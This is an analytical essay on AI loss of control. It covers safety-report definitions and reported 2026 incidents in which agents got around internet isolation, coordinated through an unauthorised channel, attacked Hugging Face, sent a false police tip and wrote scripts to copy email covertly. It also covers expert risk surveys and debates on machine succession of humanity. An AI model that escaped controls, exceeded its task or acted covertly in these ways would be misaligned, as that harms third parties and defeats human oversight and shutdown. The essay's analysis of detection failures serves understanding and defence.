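The best-known definition of loss of control covers only the worst cases. It comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. The report defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

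The new wording combines two different situations. If regaining control is extremely costly, people have failed badly to stop the system but can still recover. If it is impossible, the loss may be irreversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on this difference, which makes sense because emergency plans for regaining control are useful only while people can still regain it. The paper adds that losing control permanently would not always lead to extinction, since people might survive with little influence.

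The definition also doesn't specify who bears the cost. A month without training might be extremely costly to an AI company even if hardly anyone outside it noticed.

Other official definitions start lower on the scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to a failed stop. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", which amount to overstepping. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) describes them as significant actions by highly capable agents that exceed the limits of their task or of human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. An event can therefore be a control incident under the American guidance but fall well short of loss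 of control in the Safety Report.

Bengio and colleagues say such a loss would require three things: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives the system an opportunity. In February they judged that no current system was capable enough. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The judgement about long tasks looked dated within five months, after agents at OpenAI had worked together on an attack for several days.

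### What AI systems did in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

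Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The 700 seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test awarded points. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the report.

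On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April. People had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes what each model did. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

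Other developers and testers have reported similar behaviour. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes a Google Gemini model that entered three companies' systems in May and an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found 19 unauthorised actions against real online projects and people in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not the failure rate of products on sale.

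All these cases are overstepping, and most fit the limited version of instrumental convergence that survives Gallow's criticism. The agents had goals that people had assigned, and access to other computers or to the scoring rules would help with those goals, so they could act this way without any wish to rule. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly treats software like a person. That is a fair objection to the headlines, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the intrusion.

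OpenAI also stopped work on its own systems after finding problems. *Path to Astra*, which it published in September 2026, describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. On 20 September an agent in training got past a limit on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models using tools, according to the Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Soon afterwards Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

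These decisions are good evidence that in September OpenAI could still switch off its strongest systems. They caused delay and lost revenue, but no hospital or power grid failed as a result. A company would find the same decision much harder if such services depended on the model.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, a safety measure caused a new problem.

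### Whether anyone could have stopped the July attack

Of these cases, only the July attack has a strong claim to be a failed stop. Agents had access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

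Stuart Russell calls this a significant loss of control. He told a conference in November that the agents had taken over "a large part of OpenAI as well". OpenAI says, more mildly, that they compromised "parts" of its research infrastructure. Neither account describes the agents defeating an attempt to stop them. OpenAI failed to notice them at first, and contained them once it did. This should probably still count as a failure to stop them, because the victim suffers the same damage whether it cannot stop the agents or does not know there is anything to stop. But the remedy for OpenAI was better monitoring, whereas agents that could resist shutdown would call for much more than that.

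People who find the episode reassuring can point to the investigation that followed. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outsiders it allowed to examine its agents' actions wrote another 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Investigations of this kind made airlines safer. In its report, OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The attack also seems to have done far less damage than a hostile state could have with the same access.

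The evidence from the weeks before the attack is less reassuring. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the public has mostly OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. The reader who quoted the reluctant agent still wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, without the company having any right to set the terms.

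Fast detection matters because software can act quickly. OpenAI noticed the activity 12 days after 7 July, when the period under investigation began. In the earlier calculation about selection, a trait with a 10% advantage took about four days to spread to almost every copy of a program that copied itself hourly. Nothing suggests that the agents in this case were reproducing, but if they had been, checking every 12 days would have been far too slow to control how they evolved.

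Nobody knows how many cases have gone unnoticed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The rise may partly reflect wider use of agents, or more people looking for incidents after the news about Hugging Face. METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). In December, Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argued that companies had moved quickly to lock systems down, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what the systems can do. The July evidence supports her, since restrictions are little use if nobody notices when a system gets past them.

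### Power, chips and repair

No AI system is known to have come close to independence from people. The computers that run advanced AI depend on people to operate power grids, staff chip factories and replace broken parts.

These supplies would run out at very different speeds. A data centre cut off from the grid can usually run on its generators for a day or two before it needs more fuel. Hardware lasts longer. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days in which unexpected faults interrupted training on 16,384 chips 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. Software restarted the work with very little human help, but it can't replace a burnt-out part. If 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years. Losing the supply of new chips would take the longest to have an effect, but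 that supply would also be the hardest to replace, because a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips.

For now, AI systems depend on people to run power stations, so a system that killed or disabled those people would soon stop as well. A system that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to keep them alive and working. But this dependence does not protect people from a system that fails to plan that far ahead, or from one that causes a disaster by accident.

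It also doesn't guarantee that people could shut a system down. They would have to know where it was running and be willing to switch off everything else on the same machines. The Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in 2008, was still on more than a million of them three years later, although Microsoft had published a fix before the worm appeared. The owners unknowingly paid for the electricity it used. A leading AI model needs much more computing power than a worm, so hidden copies would be easier to find, at least until models with similar abilities can run on smaller machines.

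The feral AI over which Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues could survive every attempt to delete it and still depend completely on people for power and hardware. Müller and colleagues' argument is therefore mainly about people failing to shut an AI down. It applies to AI becoming independent of people only if machines also take over mining, manufacturing and repair.

The arguments about irreversibility are different. The second species argument is about what would follow if machines became better than people at the tasks that keep people in control and could act without human help. The cases of 2026 don't meet that condition. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require machines to act without human help, because in their account people keep supplying the machines and lose the ability to redirect them. The typical lifetimes of species and Gott's formula give at most a very rough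 starting probability for irreversibility, and they are irrelevant to whether a company can stop its own agents.

### What experts forecast

There are no past cases of humanity permanently losing control from which to calculate the chance, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys, questioning people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when about 15% of the people contacted responded.

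Each respondent to the 2023 survey answered one of three versions of a question, assigned at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and the third added a limit of 100 years to the basic version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to the basic version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

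AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a news article from the Czech site SMARTmania, reports 1,489 estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted replied. The median has doubled since 2023 if both figures come from questions with the same wording, but the question about human inability to control AI already had a median of 10% in 2023. Respondents answered more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face, so the survey can't show how it affected opinion.

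| Group asked | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023, basic version | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023, through inability to control AI | The same | None | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023, with a limit | The same | 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | None reported | Median 10% |
| Panel of more than 270 AI risk experts, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 5 years | 10% |

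The panel's figure comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, which attributes it to the MIT AI Risk Initiative and says it assumes no further safeguards. The panel appears to be the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose 272 members nearly all had at least two years' experience working on AI risk. The panel's estimate is similar to the latest one from AI Impacts but concerns a much smaller event. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but that is about 0.01% of the world's population, and humans would still be in control afterwards.

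The 2023 medians also contradict each other. Human inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the group that read the narrower question gave the higher median, probably because the outcome is easier to imagine when a specific cause is named than when people have to think of causes themselves. Each respondent saw only one version, so none of them was inconsistent, but the result shows that a gap between 5% and 10% means little.

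The form of the answer can matter even more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0 or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it also means the surveys measure rough levels of concern better than exact probabilities.

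Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking about extinction in this way makes the danger seem larger. AI Impacts partly answers this by pointing to respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate was also 5%, so the result did not come from people who were already worried about AI. The question itself could still have affected the answers, because every respondent read about extinction.

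Answers can vary even more with who is asked than with how the question is worded. When an audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question, the median was between 40 and 60%, but they had chosen to attend, and their question specified that AI development would continue unimpeded. Individual forecasts are also hard to compare, because two people can give different numbers without disagreeing if their forecasts rest on different assumptions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

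A small change in wording can shorten a forecast by years. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which leaves about four years.

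In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person can reasonably hold that policy preference whether they put the danger at 2% or 50%.

None of these questions is only about irreversibility. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes it, but AI Impacts says it doesn't know how respondents divided their estimates between extinction and disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Someone who expects machines to run the world while people live comfortably might not call that "severe", so they might answer 1% even if they think permanent loss of control is quite likely. Separate questions about extinction, survivors who could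 never regain control, and a loss of control that people could still reverse would be clearer, with the same date for each.

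## Whether being succeeded by descendants or machines counts as a loss

Some researchers expect machines to succeed humans and think people should be pleased, as parents are when their children outdo them. Surveys of AI researchers nonetheless group human extinction with "severe disempowerment", as if everyone who expected either outcome would regret it.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this comparison famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to grow out of human culture and learn what people know. People would live well from the machines' work for a time, but the machines would eventually pursue their own ends and humanity would fade away. Moravec also imagined a way for individuals to join the machines. A robot surgeon would replace a conscious patient's brain, one thin layer at a time, with a computer simulation that behaved identically.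 If a person is a pattern of activity rather than a particular piece of tissue, the patient would survive and become one of the successors.

Parents, however, grow old and die whether or not they have children, so they lose little by being succeeded by them. Van Valen found that species don't age in this way, so humanity has no approaching natural death that would make stepping aside a small loss.

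In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a Quillette essay against proposals to halt AI research, Hanson argues that AIs would be "literally our descendants". He defines genes broadly, as whatever parts of people shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that on this definition most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human traits such as laughter, friendship and a liking for law, and he expects AIs that build other AIs to pass these traits on. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, so he considers it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AIs because they are strange.

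But people don't have to want what natural selection favours. By that standard, using contraception is also a mistake, yet few people who use it regret it. The argument also requires human traits to survive many generations of AI design, and Hendrycks argues that competition would remove some of those traits.

Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban space travel because settlers might one day outnumber the people of Earth and kill them. He argues that until settlers exist, they are only one possible kind of descendant, so there is no rival group to fear. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be poorly suited to space. With AI, that exception could cover almost everyone who has children, because AIs could compete with those children for land, energy and income.

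### Different values in every generation

Hanson also argues that every generation loses control to successors with different values. In 2012 he replied to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned about machines that don't share human values. He replaced "machines" with "descendants" in a passage of theirs and claimed that the worry applied just as well. In the reply, reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he argues that values change faster when human capacities grow faster. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. As growth speeds up, more of the change happens within a single lifetime, so older people have to live among more powerful successors whose values they dislike.

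In Hanson's history of the world economy, output doubled every 909 years in the farming era, so someone who lived to 80 saw less than a tenth of a doubling. With a doubling time of 20 years, the same person would see four. If output doubled every two weeks, four doublings would take eight weeks. Nobody has shown that values change in step with output, but if they did, people could become as out of date in those eight weeks as the very old are now.

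Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until researchers knew how to give machines stable, desirable goals. Hanson calls this approach value totalitarianism, because a central power would have to stop every other team from creating successors with unapproved values. He points out that people teach children values but are revolted by brainwashing that leaves children unable to question what they were taught. He concedes that the approach deserves consideration.

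A response published with the reprint objects that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but nobody would treat it like one. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. The response adds that developers shape an AI's values whatever they do, so a team that builds an unfriendly system has "brainwashed" it as much as a team that builds a friendly one. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between creating Bob instead of Alice and brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob, which overrides values she already has.

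Another reader pointed out that human generations seldom have both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents. This objection depends on how much human values can vary. In a dialogue in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Robin says anthropology shows that people are highly malleable. A speaker called Katja answers that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less than the means of pursuing them, possibly because people are biological creatures. If she is right, grandchildren will differ from us less than machines could, and Hanson's comparison understates the risk.

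### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, goes further than Hanson. He gave a keynote called *AI Succession* in July 2023, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he set out the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
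2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, though the successors could be "augmented humans" instead of machines. The last step is the weakest because intelligence alone did not give humans their power, an objection that also applies to the second species argument. Including augmented humans also makes the conclusion much easier to satisfy, since a world run by people with brain implants might count.

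Sutton doesn't claim in any of the four steps that succession would be good, and he accepts that it could turn out badly. He welcomes it for other reasons. People can produce intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how their children's minds work. Sutton thinks the makers of designed minds will understand them and so be able to improve them. He counts this change from replication to design as one of four great stages in the history of the universe. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

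Today's AI systems fit this description poorly because even their developers only partly understand them. In this respect they are more like children than bridges. Also, a later stage of the universe is not necessarily better than an earlier one.

Patel accepted the four steps but did not find kinship with our successors very reassuring. Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would calmly hand power to a generation of them. He also compared the Industrial Revolution with the Bolshevik Revolution. A Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was coming.

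Sutton replied that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. The title of another interview with Sutton, Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, makes a stronger claim. Most individuals never had control, but humans acting together have sometimes steered large outcomes, as when governments banned commercial whaling. People with little influence now could also lose that influence.

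Sutton considers it "aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, and would rather people concentrated on their families and other local goals. Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them honesty and a refusal to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton largely agreed, and added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. This condition is hard to combine with the first step of his argument, that no institution can decide for humanity. If so, none can refuse succession on humanity's behalf, and people who object may get it anyway.

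### What competition could remove

Sutton and Moravec assume that successors would have lives worth celebrating. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that unrestrained competition could produce capable agents whose lives contain nothing we value, or who have no experiences at all.

He imagines minds that run as software and can buy parts of their thinking from specialists, as companies now buy accounting services. A mind might replace its arithmetic with a better module, then its planning, and so on. Minds that replaced more of themselves would work more efficiently and multiply faster. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that cooperate very well, and contain no conscious beings.

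In another of his scenarios, the agents stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, music and play may have evolved partly because they advertise health and intelligence to potential mates and allies. Minds that could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them would no longer need such displays, and minds that gave up these activities would have more time to earn income and copy themselves.

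Even a small difference in growth rates would matter eventually. Suppose 99% of minds keep time for friendship and art and grow in number by 1% a year, while the other 1% only work and grow by 2%. After about 930 years, the proportions would be reversed. The first group would still have multiplied roughly 10,000-fold, but it would be in danger once resources ran short and the two groups had to compete for what was left.

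Bostrom doesn't predict these outcomes, but he argues that if competition did favour them, the only remedy might be a singleton, a single authority at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government or something much worse, and it could tax or restrict the agents that would otherwise crowd out everyone else. It comes close to what Hanson calls value totalitarianism. Both think competition can change what our descendants value, but Bostrom worries more about the result and Hanson about the power needed to prevent it.

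### How much control to want

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or share it. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. Someone with this outlook doesn't expect a powerful mind to be good unless somebody has made it good. Carlsmith's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

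*An even deeper atheism* considers what follows if a small error in a powerful agent's values would ruin the future. Whoever is in charge would then need to keep very tight control. But people's values differ too, and might differ more if each person had superhuman power and unlimited time to reflect, so anyone who fears a machine with slightly wrong values should also fear most other people in the same position. It seems more reasonable to conclude that some differences are tolerable, and then to ask which differences between people and machines are tolerable too.

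In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) wants humans to be a species that aliens wouldn't fear the way people fear "paperclippers", imaginary AIs that turn everything into paperclips. Most people already accept similar limits on what they may take. For example, a gardener doesn't seize a neighbour's neglected plot, even if roses would grow much better there in the gardener's care. A person could likewise want humans to keep a secure share of the future without claiming the right to dictate all of it.

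People can want a share of the future without proving that humans are the best possible beings. *Alignment and succession*, an essay against the view that machines should replace people, argues that people may protect themselves and their lineage without justifying this in "objective" terms. This argument is a good defence of people who refuse to die for a more impressive successor, but a weaker justification for controlling galaxies that no human will ever visit. A commenter imagined someone who comes to regard an AI as an heir and chooses it over having children. That choice would meet Sutton's condition that change be voluntary, at least for that person.

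*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* instead addresses an impartial observer who cares only about how far intelligence develops. It argues that humanity comes from a process that has kept improving since the first life, whereas AI has barely begun to improve by itself and might stagnate if it destroyed us. The argument relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb much like Gott's formula, so its conclusion also depends on the starting date, and an AI trained on human writing could be credited with much of humanity's record.

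### Becoming one individual

People and machines might also merge, so that neither replaced the other. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey explains how two lineages can become one unit of selection, which varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. Complex cells began this way, when two free-living microbes joined and came to reproduce as one.

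An experiment in the paper shows how outside conditions can start the process. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, so that each mixed community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones, each from about 100 cells. When they picked the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the yellowest communities, mixed communities persisted. The strains had no tendency to cooperate, but the selection rule made each community's survival depend on keeping both strains.

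Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold. In theoretical models, the partners eventually evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable without the scaffold. He suggests that a law could act as a scaffold for humans and AI if it required everyone to have an AI device and to copy what it has learned onto their children's devices. Pairs of people and devices would then differ from one another, and children's pairs would resemble their parents'. Selection could act on the pairs and make each partner more dependent on the other. AI devices differ from the tools people have long depended on, such as hammers, because they learn from their owners and respond. Rainey worries that a government or religious group might tamper with what parents pass on.

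In later work with the ecologist Michael Hochberg, he considers what a merged individual might be like. Humans could supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that the two researchers want people to study past transitions in order to steer this one and keep human agency.

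AI differs from the microbes in one important way, because people made it. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) therefore discusses transitions in which a lineage produces the new component itself. Some contagious cancers show that a lineage can at least create a separate evolving population. One began as a dog's own cells and now spreads from dog to dog. The paper considers three ways in which AI might become part of a new individual:

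- AI systems that don't reproduce could persist as infrastructure and change which people succeed.
- AI systems that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with humans.
- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children.

Humans and AI would form a new individual only if they reproduced together and their offspring inherited the combination. Infrastructure alone wouldn't meet this test, however much people depended on it, because nothing made of both humans and AI would reproduce. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper sets out conditions for recognising a merger and doesn't predict one.

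Today's AI mostly fails the test. Parents hand down phones and subscriptions, but a company usually trains one model for millions of customers, so a child's chatbot resembles the neighbours' as much as the parents'. Selection can't favour one family's combination of people and AI if children don't inherit what makes it different. Companies also replace their models many times within one human generation, so their decisions would shape the AI long before differences in family size could.

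Such a transition may be more likely in businesses. Rainey suggests that a firm could store its routines, training and decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site, and recruit new people there. Firms that copied themselves most reliably would spread, and they would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI. This passes the test only in part, because the employees would still have children independently of the firm, and the new firm would inherit the jobs but not the people in them. For the employees, the result would look much like gradual disempowerment.

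Merging also wouldn't guarantee humans an equal role. When complex cells formed, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes, keeping only 37 in humans. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would not be "necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable organisation. But that stability benefited the whole cell, and mitochondria, unlike people, have no wishes. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. People inside a merged individual could therefore keep their own thoughts and dislike what it did.

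### Three futures compared

Survival, control, continuity of values and the welfare of successors usually go together in discussions of human dominance, but they can come apart.

| Future | Do humans survive? | Do humans keep control? | Do present values continue? | Do the successors live well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandchildren with different values | Yes | Yes, but their grandparents don't | In part | They can |
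| A humanity that depends on AI but still directs it | Yes | Yes, while it can change course | Perhaps | Yes, while the AI works |
| Machines that flourish after a peaceful human extinction | No | No | Only if the machines share them | Yes, if they are conscious |

Most people would not call it a loss for humanity if grandchildren built a future their grandparents would have hated. Many Europeans of 1700 accepted slavery and would have been shocked to learn that their descendants abolished it. Preserving values is therefore only as good as the values themselves, and Hanson is right that nobody can expect all of their values to last. But grandchildren can still reverse their own decisions if they dislike them, so humanity stays in control.

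People can depend on something and still control it. The world's eight billion people depend on farming because they could not live by foraging, but they still decide what to plant. People who relied on AI for food and medicine would be in a similar position if they could give the systems new instructions, repair them and replace them one at a time. They would no longer be able to do without AI, which is a real but limited loss. If the systems began to ignore instructions, people would lose control without any immediate change in how well they lived.

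Suppose that machines provide everything people want, and couples everywhere choose to have one child on average. The population roughly halves each generation. It falls below a million after 13 generations, or about 400 years, and eventually the last people die in comfort, without anyone having killed or broken a law. People who agree that this will happen could still disagree about whether to prevent it. Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness might welcome it if the machines were happy and numerous enough. Someone who wants human beings to continue would count it as the worst possible loss, however kind the machines were. A third person might mind only if the machines had no use for friendship or music.

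If the machines were not conscious, even someone who cares only about happiness should call the outcome a disaster, because nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a machine trained on human writing could describe joy convincingly without feeling any. If people stayed in control, they could study the question for centuries and still decide to hand control to machines. Waiting would mean losing some happiness if happy machines could have existed sooner, but if humans died out before answering the question and the machines felt nothing, nobody could correct the mistake.
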